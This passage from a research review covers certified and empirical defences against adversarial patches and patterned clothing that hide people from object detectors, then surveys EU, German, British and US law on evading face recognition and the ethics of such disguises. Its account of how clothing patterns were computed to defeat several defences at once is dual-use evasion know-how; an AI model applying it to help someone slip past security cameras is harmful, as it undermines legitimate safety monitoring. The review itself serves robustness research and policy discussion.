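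The classifier must also cope with having parts of the picture blanked out. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures for two normally trained networks, against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. A mask can easily hide the part that distinguishes one sign from another. With training on masked pictures, the figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. Each network was trained only once and tested on 2,000 pictures, but gains of more than 50 points are unlikely to be chance.

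*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids PatchCleanser's second round of masking. It arranges the masks so that exactly k of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If the masked pictures get different labels, the software returns a label that appears exactly k times. This requires far fewer runs, and the paper reports up to 13.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. However, the rule seems to leave a gap. The patch is at least partly visible in the other masked pictures, and if it caused exactly k of them to get the same wrong label, the software could return that label. PatchCleanser's second round excludes this possibility.

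PatchCleanser's certificates are also of little help to someone operating a camera, because they apply to unaltered pictures. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this kind of test can't certify a picture in which a patch has already changed the classifier's answer. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, so the classifier gives different answers for the masked and unmasked versions, and the test requires the answers to match. Their method, which uses up to four masks at once, can certify patched pictures too. It certified 35.1% of them on ImageNet with patches 16 pixels square, while the leading earlier method could certify none.

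An easier aim is to raise an alarm without recovering the right label. But an attacker can set off alarms at will, leaving the system without a correct label. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, Minority Reports, an earlier defence of this type, reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested such defences with real attacks. On ImageNet and for small patches, the share of pictures with certificates came closest to the share successfully defended, so the proofs were less pessimistic there than on simpler pictures.

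### Certificates for object detectors

For surveillance, the relevant guarantee is that a detector will still find a person wearing or holding a patch. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapted masking to this problem. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and, for each line, blanks out each side in turn. The detector runs on all 120 masked pictures as well as the original. Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker doesn't have to be given the patch's size or shape while it is running, because any line that misses the patch leaves it entirely on one side, and blanking that side removes it.

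This produces many duplicate boxes. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original picture, then merges the similar boxes that remain. An attacker might create a false box to make ObjectSeeker discard a correct one. If 70% of the correct box lies on the person and 30% on the background, though, a false box that contains more than 60% of it must include some of the person, so at least one box still touches them.

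To certify an object, the software checks every position that a patch of a given size could take. For each position, at least one masked picture must hide the patch and still produce a box for the object that would survive the merging. *Certified recall* is the share of all labelled objects that pass. The table gives it for a square patch covering 1% of the picture, using YOLOR, a fast detector, on two public collections of photographs, VOC and COCO. The confidence thresholds are those at which ObjectSeeker found 80% of the objects in unaltered VOC pictures and 60% in unaltered COCO pictures.

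| Position of the patch | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

These certificates guarantee only that a box with the right class will overlap part of the object, however slightly. A box around a person's foot would satisfy the guarantee, although the usual overlap test would count it as a miss. Such a box may be enough to trigger an alarm, but it doesn't ensure that a tracker can follow the person. The certificates also don't rule out false boxes elsewhere.

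The last row applies to disguises worn on the body, where more than four in five objects have no guarantee even if the patch covers only 1% of the picture. Patterned clothes can cover much more than that when the wearer is close to the camera. They may also appear as several separate areas. In a test on 200 VOC pictures, certified recall fell to 5.1% with two patches that each covered 0.5% of the picture.

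## What protects detectors against patches and patterned clothing?

Several defences work well against patches whose makers didn't know about them, but clothes designed with the defences in mind have got past most of them. Nearly all these defences lack a proof that they will withstand new attacks, so a better attack could still defeat them.

### What the defences look for

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* divides the defences into four families. The most common approach is to find the patch and cover it before the detector processes the picture. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and weakens them. Jedi looks for high *entropy*, a measure of how varied the pixels in a small window are:

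H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the window's pixels that have a particular value. A window of plain wall, with the same value everywhere, has an entropy of 0. If four values are equally common the entropy is 2, and if 64 are equally common it is 6. Computed patches tend to be busy and score high, though so can a hedge. Jedi completes the outline of the suspicious area with a neural network and then paints over it.

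SAC (Segment and Complete) and NAPGuard each use a second network trained to recognize patches. SAC's marks the patch's pixels, while NAPGuard's draws a box round the patch. *DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to regenerate the picture, replacing the patch with harmless content rather than masking it. It reports strong resistance to adaptive attacks, but other researchers have yet to confirm this, and DiffPure, another defence based on a diffusion model, did much worse when other researchers retested it.

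A layer inside the detector outputs a list of numbers for each part of the picture, and the list's size (its L2 norm) is usually larger where there is a patch. Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) scales down any list whose size exceeds a set limit, so the patch can no longer outweigh the rest of the person. If the limit is 5, for example, the list (6, 8), which has a size of 10, shrinks to (3, 4), while (1, 2) stays the same.

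The Universal Defensive Frame (UDF) adds a border of computed pixels around the picture, without searching it for a patch. Its designers trained the border against an attacking patch so that it helps the detector find people. The fourth family of defences is adversarial training, which changes the detector's own parameters. Researchers had mostly trained detectors this way on faint noise spread over the whole picture, rather than on patches or clothes.

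### Eleven defences compared

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven patch defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to compute 94 patches, then pasted these onto photographs to make 94,000 pictures. They computed the patches with full access to the detector but without taking the defence into account. The table shows the average precision (AP) for detecting people with each of the nine defences that have no proven guarantee.

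| Defence | What it looks for | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | |
| NutNet | areas unlike the pictures a generative model learned from | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | areas that don't fit their surroundings or compress differently | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | patches, using a trained detector | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | patches, using a trained detector | 63.1% | 26.6% |
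| SAC | patches, using a trained network that outlines them | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | high entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | unusually strong internal signals | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | areas unlike the pictures a diffusion model learned from | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The top three are almost equal on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case result. PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video. Zheng and colleagues separately tested the two defences that come with proofs, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Against one patch on YOLOv3, DetectorGuard reached 68.5% and ObjectSeeker 69.2%, while NutNet reached 87.4% and the undefended detector 32.2%.

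A defence that locates patches accurately doesn't necessarily help the detector find the person behind them. NAPGuard located patches best, while NutNet was only average at this. PAD tends to cover too much. In a test with 30 printed patches, photographed with a phone from 3 to 9 metres away, PAD often mistook people for patches and covered them, so several other defences overtook it.

Most defences barely improved the AP against patches designed to look like natural images. Zheng and colleagues say this is because the defences learned from quite different patches. But the defences also had much less lost AP to recover, since undefended detectors reached over 70% against these patches, compared with 34% against Thys and colleagues' patch.

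Adaptive attacks greatly weakened many of the defences. Smoother patches can get past LGS, and SAC failed easily. PAD and DIFFender held up better. Zheng and colleagues explain that PAD uses a large, complicated segmentation model and DIFFender is partly random, so it is hard to compute useful gradients through either. Their better results may therefore reflect gradient masking, which makes them weak evidence of real resistance. The case for Jedi and Zmask is stronger. High entropy and strong internal signals seem to be part of what makes a patch work, so suppressing them also weakens the attack.

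### One set of clothes against nine defences

The benchmark leaves clothing to future work, but it did test larger patches. Although the defences found these more easily, they were worse at keeping people detectable, probably because covering a large patch also hides much of the person.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* shows how patch size affects FNC on the Faster R-CNN detector. In the standard test, each side of the patch is a fifth of the diagonal of the person's box, so the patch covers 10% of a box twice as high as it is wide. At this size, FNC kept the AP above 53% even against an adaptive patch, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. With sides 1.5 times as long, the patch covers 22.5% of the same box, and the FNC-defended detector did no better against an adaptive patch than the undefended detector did against an ordinary one. Against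 patches computed without knowledge of FNC, the AP stayed above 60%.

People can't easily carry a large board, so the researchers turned to clothes. They used a 3D model of a clothed person and adjusted the pattern pixel by pixel, without trying to make it look natural. They also shifted the pattern slightly at random as they adjusted it, because clothes sit differently on different bodies.

A pattern computed against one version of the detector often failed against another. The team therefore computed a pattern against three versions at once: undefended, defended by FNC, and adversarially trained on faint noise. They printed it on cloth, made a shirt and trousers, and filmed two people, 178 to 188 cm tall, wearing them while turning in a circle. An attack counted as successful if the detector drew no "person" box with both confidence and overlap above 0.5. The table compares these clothes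 with a set whose pattern was computed only against the undefended detector.

| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Clothes computed on the undefended detector | Clothes computed on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD (entropy and abrupt changes) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE (finds and clips strong signals) | 92.2% | 94.5% |
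| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |

SAC and NAPGuard did not change the success rate, probably because their networks were trained to recognize patches rather than whole garments. The combined pattern also worked against seven defences that were not used to compute it, so many defences seem to share the same weakness.

The clothes were least effective from the side, but from the front they succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Averaged over all angles, their success rate generally fell with distance but stayed above 20% at every distance tested.

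The team had full access to the detector and to two of the defences, so these figures describe a well-informed attacker. An attacker who knew only the undefended detector would have got the results in the first column, where adversarial training stopped nearly every attempt. The overlap limit of 0.5 may also make the attacks look more successful than they were, as it did for AdvTexture on the same detector.

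### Training on patches and faint noise

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of adversarial training for both patches and clothes. Training only on small patches doesn't prepare a detector for a pattern that covers the whole body. A detector trained this way had an AP of 1.6% against AdvTexture and 0.8% against AdvCaT. Very large patches can hide so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from. In one comparison, doubling the patch's side length cut the AP against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%.

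PBCAT therefore combines small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole picture. The noise covers a large area, as clothing does, but leaves the object recognizable. Training repeats these steps:

1. Give each object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, at a random position inside its box. A fixed position would let the detector use the patch to work out where the box should be.
2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the half with the strongest gradients, where changes affect the loss most.
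3. Change the colour values in those squares by up to 64/255 and those in the whole picture by up to 4/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Adjust the detector's parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture.

Li and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with several defences against adaptive attacks, using digital pictures throughout. The table shows the AP for people.

| Defence | Unaltered photographs | Thys and colleagues' patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
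|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| FNC | 96.8% | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Training on faint noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Even training on faint noise alone protected better against clothes than the defences designed for patches did. PBCAT roughly doubled AP against AdvTexture and lost less than one percentage point on unaltered photographs. But the benefit varied with the detector. On DN-DETR, which has a different design, AP was 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

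Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for faint noise alone. Li and colleagues reduced the computation by using each gradient calculation twice, once to update the perturbation and once to update the detector. They also started from a network that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet, which the 44 hours don't include. They left out the YOLO detectors because no such network was available for them, although makers of adversarial clothing target YOLO most often.

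Some clothing attacks are also stronger than AdvTexture and AdvCaT. AdvTexture's pattern has to repeat across the cloth, and AdvCaT's has to look like camouflage. The unrestricted pattern in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes* reduced a detector trained on faint noise to an AP of 6.0%, compared with the 30.5% and 39.6% in the table. PBCAT's figures might also fall sharply against such a pattern.

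### Blurring suspicious detail

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a defence that combines adversarial training with a search for unusually strong contrasts. It uses a *wavelet transform*, which measures contrast at several scales. The software first converts the picture to greyscale and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. In each block it subtracts the left column from the right, the top row from the bottom, and one diagonal from the other, then halves the results. A plain block gives three zeros, while a block with 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right in both rows gives −0.8, 0 and 0.

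The software then merges each block into a single value and repeats the calculation on this coarser picture. It blurs any area where the differences are above a threshold. At a coarse scale, it can pick up the outline of a distant person and blur the whole body, so the detector runs on four versions of the picture, one unblurred and three blurred based on one, two or three scales. The software merges the resulting boxes.

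A low-contrast pattern can easily evade blurring alone, so the method adds a detector trained on faint noise. Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks. One followed the gradient through the entire defence, another also penalized strong contrasts, and the third kept the pattern within a narrow range of colours. With a patch like the one Thys and colleagues made, the lowest AP in these attacks was 58.8% for blurring alone and 88.0% with adversarial training. The table shows what blurring adds to an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN in digital tests.

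| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 55.5% | 88.0% |
| Xu and colleagues' T-shirt patch | 9.6% | 62.0% |
| AdvTexture | 29.1% | 70.1% |
| AdvCaT | 39.6% | 54.6% |

The paper doesn't compare blurring with PBCAT, but it and the PBCAT paper report nearly identical figures for training on faint noise, so their results can be roughly compared. Blurring does better than PBCAT against the patch and AdvTexture, and about as well against AdvCaT.

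The reasoning of Zhang and colleagues seems to have a gap. They argue that a low-contrast pattern must also be a small change to the picture, which adversarial training can handle, but they prove only the reverse, that a small change produces little contrast. A broad area of one colour can change the pixels greatly yet have contrast only at its edges. This may be why AdvCaT, which uses large areas of camouflage colours, was the most successful attack. If such patterns worked well on a small patch, an attack that penalized contrast should have found them, but a whole garment has much more room for them.

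The researchers also tested the defence on films of people wearing real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, with 192 frames for each. It reached an AP of 100% on both. But the clothes were designed to fool an undefended detector, and adversarial training alone scored 99% and 100%, so the test can't show what blurring adds. Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on similar films and reported only that it found the wearer in most frames. Neither defence has yet been tested against printed clothes designed to defeat it, the test that the nine earlier defences failed. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University is a co-author of both defences, of the paper that broke the earlier ones, and of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, so attacks by other groups would be especially useful.

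The full method also slows the detector from about 44 pictures a second to 18 on one graphics card, because each picture takes 56.8 milliseconds instead of 22.5. With one blurred version instead of four, each picture takes only 23.3 milliseconds, but the AP against the patch drops from 88.0% to 78.9%. For YOLOv8, the researchers had to replace the detector's main network before adversarial training. The resulting detector had an AP of only 66.3% on unaltered photographs, which is a serious drawback for an ordinary camera system.

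### What an operator can add

Operators can retrain their software on patterns that people have published or worn. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their large collection of patches, which raised the AP by 15 percentage points on average. Retraining also helped against two kinds of patch that weren't in the collection. SAC's result against Wu and colleagues' patches rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, but Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

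But an attacker can respond with a new pattern. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this over five rounds in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, each time computing new patches against YOLOv10 and then retraining it on them. Retraining protected against the first patch and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered pictures. When they trained on only the newest patch in each round, patches still lowered the AP by an average of 10 percentage points more than plain grey squares did. Training on three new patches at a time helped, but the detector became worse at resisting patches from the previous round. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training data solved that problem.

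Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough to protect detectors against patches. Patches from later rounds also worked better on other detectors, so retraining could push attackers towards more general patterns. However, the attacker in these tests had full access to every retrained detector. Someone wearing a printed shirt doesn't have that access and can't change the pattern when the detector is updated.

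A second detector with a different design should also help, because a pattern then has to fool both. The clothing texture in *VFACamou* hid people from YOLOv3 only 40.3% of the time, so it could hide someone from both YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN no more often than that. In tests of Li and colleagues' hardened detectors, a patch computed on FCOS reduced that detector's AP to 58% but left Faster R-CNN's at about 80%. These results are for detectors tested separately, and running two together would also produce more false alarms. An attacker who knows both designs can compute a pattern against the two at once, as Xu and colleagues did for their T-shirt. *DetectorGuard* (2021) adds a different kind of check, for signs of objects that the main detector missed, and this check provably works for some objects.

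An operator can also add a thermal camera, but none of the defence tests above used one, so they can't show how much protection it would give.

Software can also compare frames over time. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes ADAV, a check for self-driving vehicles that compares the detector's boxes with those from an earlier frame and looks for a patch if they have suddenly changed. This suits a car whose detector stops finding all objects at once as the car approaches a patch. A person who walks into view already wearing a disguise may cause no such change, but most disguises fail in some frames, so the wearer seems to appear and vanish mid-scene. Jia and colleagues' tracking results suggest that such checks could be effective, although those results come from driving videos, not from footage of people in patterned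 clothes.

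## What does the law say about hiding from automated recognition?

The EU's AI Act will require makers of face-recognition systems to guard against adversarial examples, and it already restricts police use of face recognition on live video. Most rules that affect people trying to avoid recognition are older and concern masks or number plates. A patterned shirt that leaves the face bare probably falls outside most of these rules, but face paint and coatings on a number plate are legally riskier.

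### What makers must do

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, calls for measures against poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) place adversarial attacks under this paragraph in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) mentions at least 20 duties in the Act on security, safety or robustness, and singles this one out as an explicit demand for protection from adversarial attacks.

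Makers have to take suitable measures but don't have to make the system immune. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and prescribes no particular attack or attack budget for testing. The people drafting technical standards and measurement methods will have to supply these details, and Nolte and colleagues intend their analysis to help them. This will be difficult because a defence can stop every published pattern and still fail against a new one, so testing only known patterns would prove little about a system's robustness.

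The duty may also not cover the systems that adversarial clothing usually targets. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification, which is software that identifies people at a distance by comparing them with a database. A detector that only draws boxes round people or cars doesn't identify anyone. Unless it is part of a listed system, its maker may have no duty under Article 15.

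The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for systems listed in Annex III, including those for law enforcement, to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. It also mentions a grace period that can spare systems already on the market.

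### When police may search live video for a face

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a threatened terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The Omnibus added two bans to Article 5, but these concern AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains.

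Police can use the exceptions only if their country passes its own law allowing it. Germany has now done this for its Federal Police, who are responsible for railway stations, airports and borders. The Bundestag voted for the change in July 2026, but too few members were present for the required majority. It repeated the vote in September, as ZDFheute's *Die Bundespolizei darf jetzt KI und Gesichtserkennung nutzen* describes, and the upper house also approved the law. CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026) reports that it took effect on 28 October.

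The wording comes from the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), in which the interior committee added the new powers to the bill. Police may search for people who pose an urgent danger to life or to the security of the state, people whom they have specific reasons to expect to commit terrorist offences, certain victims of crime, and missing people in serious danger. A search works as follows:

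1. A senior Federal Police official applies to a local court. The application states the place, the duration and the reasons, and names the software and its manufacturer.
2. The court can allow the search for up to 72 hours and extend it by up to 72 hours at a time. In an emergency the official can order it directly, but the order lapses if the court doesn't confirm it within 24 hours.
3. Police put the person's photograph and biometric template, much like the embeddings described earlier, into a separate file. The software compares these with live pictures and may not search stored recordings.
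4. Two trained officers separately check each match that the software suggests, although one is enough in an emergency. If the match is wrong, police may not keep the data collected for it.

In these checks, two officers compare the pictures, but only for matches that the software suggests. They may therefore catch a disguise that makes the software mistake its wearer for a wanted person, but not one that prevents a match.

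The ban on searching recordings also helps the wearer, because the Federal Police can't use this power to run a better model on the video later. Other laws may allow it. A bill that the Bundestag sent to committee in July 2026 would let investigators automatically compare faces from criminal cases with pictures on the public internet. According to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026), they could do this only for serious offences and when other methods were unlikely to work. If the bill passes, investigators could choose their software years after someone posted a cloaked photograph, which is the main objection to cloaks.

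A second new power lets the Federal Police use software to look for weapons, people in danger, and movements that suggest a crime, such as somebody drawing back a fist. It doesn't involve identifying anyone. An officer must then check whether the danger is real. If it is, the software may mark the person and follow them through the live pictures. This is similar to the behaviour analysis in the Berlin pilot, which this law doesn't cover because the cameras there belong to the state police.

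The law may eventually produce some evidence about how well live recognition works. Police must log the number of false matches. Starting two years after a system goes into use, a scientific institution must also help them evaluate the effectiveness of both powers and their impact on fundamental rights. But a log of false matches can't show how many wanted people the system missed. Measuring that would require sending volunteers past the cameras, some of them in disguise.

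Another law like the German one may follow. KriPoZ (2026) contains a proposal to give the Federal Criminal Police Office a similar power against international terrorism, based on the second exception in Article 5.

In Britain, the courts set the main limits on police use of facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The ruling didn't ban the technology, and police forces continued to use it under general policing powers and data-protection, equality and human-rights law. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework.

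### Masks, shirts and number plates

Germany has one of the broader laws against masks at protests. Section 17a of its federal Assembly Act forbids people to take part in an open-air assembly dressed in a way that can prevent identification and, judging by the circumstances, is meant to. The Act applies in states that haven't replaced it with their own.

The rule covers more than masks, so a patterned shirt could in principle break it. Intent would be easy to argue if the seller advertised the shirt as protection from cameras. It would be harder to show that the shirt is suited to preventing identification, since any officer can still see the wearer's face. Computed face paint is a more difficult case. Most of the models that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested still recognized most painted faces, but a court might care more about whether a police officer could recognize the wearer.

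In England and Wales, the main police power over disguises is section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act. It lets a senior officer authorize police in an area to make people remove anything they are wearing wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. Refusing is an offence. Officers could more easily justify using this power on a mask than on a shirt, because a shirt has an obvious other purpose.

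Some US states have general laws against wearing masks in public. Virginia's, for example, makes it a crime for anyone over 16 to hide a substantial part of the face with a mask, hood or other device in order to conceal their identity, with exceptions such as holiday costumes. Shirts and printed glasses don't cover enough of the face to meet that description.

Number-plate laws are stricter because drivers have a duty to be identifiable, which pedestrians generally don't have unless a country bans face coverings in public. Florida tightened its law in October 2025, making it a criminal offence rather than a traffic violation for drivers to put any material on or around a plate that interferes with its legibility or with the ability to record its details. A pattern on the plate that confuses a camera would therefore be illegal even if a person could read the number easily.

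Such a law would apply less clearly to a car like the Yaris at the DEF CON security conference, which had a patterned wrap but a legible, uncovered plate. If the wrap stopped a camera from saving a photograph, it also stopped the camera from recording the plate. But a Florida prosecutor would have to argue that film on the doors and bonnet counts as material "around" the plate, which seems a weak argument.

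### Who should be able to hide?

People can't opt out of a camera at a railway station the way they can decline to use a face-recognition phone lock. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that this changes how we should think about attacks on such systems. Security researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, but that person may be a peaceful protester or an academic checking the system for bias. The software can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that works against one works against both. Even when a company offers an opt-out, it can be unattractive, as when Clearview AI asked people to send it a picture of their government identification.

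The paper describes a hypothetical arms race in which each defence leads to more intrusive surveillance. Protesters wear masks, so a repressive state adopts software that recognizes partly covered faces. They switch to adversarial clothing, and the state hardens its software with a publicly available toolkit. When they try adversarial glasses, the state stops relying on faces and identifies them by their irises or the way they walk. The scenario assumes that the disguises work well enough to force the state to respond, which the evidence on clothing hardly supports. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the paper, is sceptical of the clothes now on sale, and wrote in August 2026, "I don't want people to mistakenly rely on this stuff."

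The debate in Germany was about cameras rather than disguises. In DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026), Michael Kolain of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy says the law "more or less suspends anonymity in public spaces". He also criticizes the governing parties for adding live recognition only days before the July vote, without a public hearing. Police unions welcomed the behaviour-recognition software, partly because it could ease staff shortages. Markus Thiel, a professor at the German Police University, accepts that such tools can seriously interfere with basic rights but thinks the police need them, provided the law is well drafted. In a speech printed in the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 72-2* (2026), the interior ministry argued that people can't enjoy freedom of movement without safe stations and airports.

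The reasons for using the cameras also count against disguises. Supporters of the German law gave the example of searching for a kidnapped child, whose kidnapper would have a strong reason to avoid recognition. But adversarial patterns add little to what he can already do by covering his face, so their benefit to offenders seems small for now, as does the protection they give everyone else.

Albert and colleagues want companies to refuse to harden recognition systems for customers who would use them against protesters. They also suggest products should log how customers use them and shut down when they detect misuse. They admit that voluntary rules have done little to stop governments from abusing commercial spyware. A seller's refusal also wouldn't prevent hardening in their own scenario, where the state does it with a free toolkit.

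In a follow-up paper, *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), Albert, Delano and colleagues examined whether researchers think about such uses. They read 91 papers on adversarial machine learning from NeurIPS 2020, a leading conference that required a statement on social impact. Of the 88 papers with a statement, 62 treated robustness as good in itself and only 11 did not. In 38, the statement presented attackers as bad and defenders as good, while eight rejected that view. These figures are weaker evidence of researchers' values than they look, because 58 of the statements mostly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work, and many of their writers may not have considered the question.

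One of the papers they quote, by Yang and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that researchers could act on it, which is that nobody can develop a method for improving robustness that works only in beneficial applications. A technique that helps a car recognize a defaced stop sign may also help a camera recognize a protester. Greater robustness can also protect bystanders, since a disguise computed to imitate someone else could lead the police to an innocent person.

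From December 2027, the AI Act will limit how far companies in the EU can follow Albert and colleagues' advice. A company could still refuse to sell face recognition to a particular police force. But if it sold a high-risk system, Article 15 would require it to take suitable measures against adversarial examples, so it couldn't deliberately leave out that protection to help protesters.
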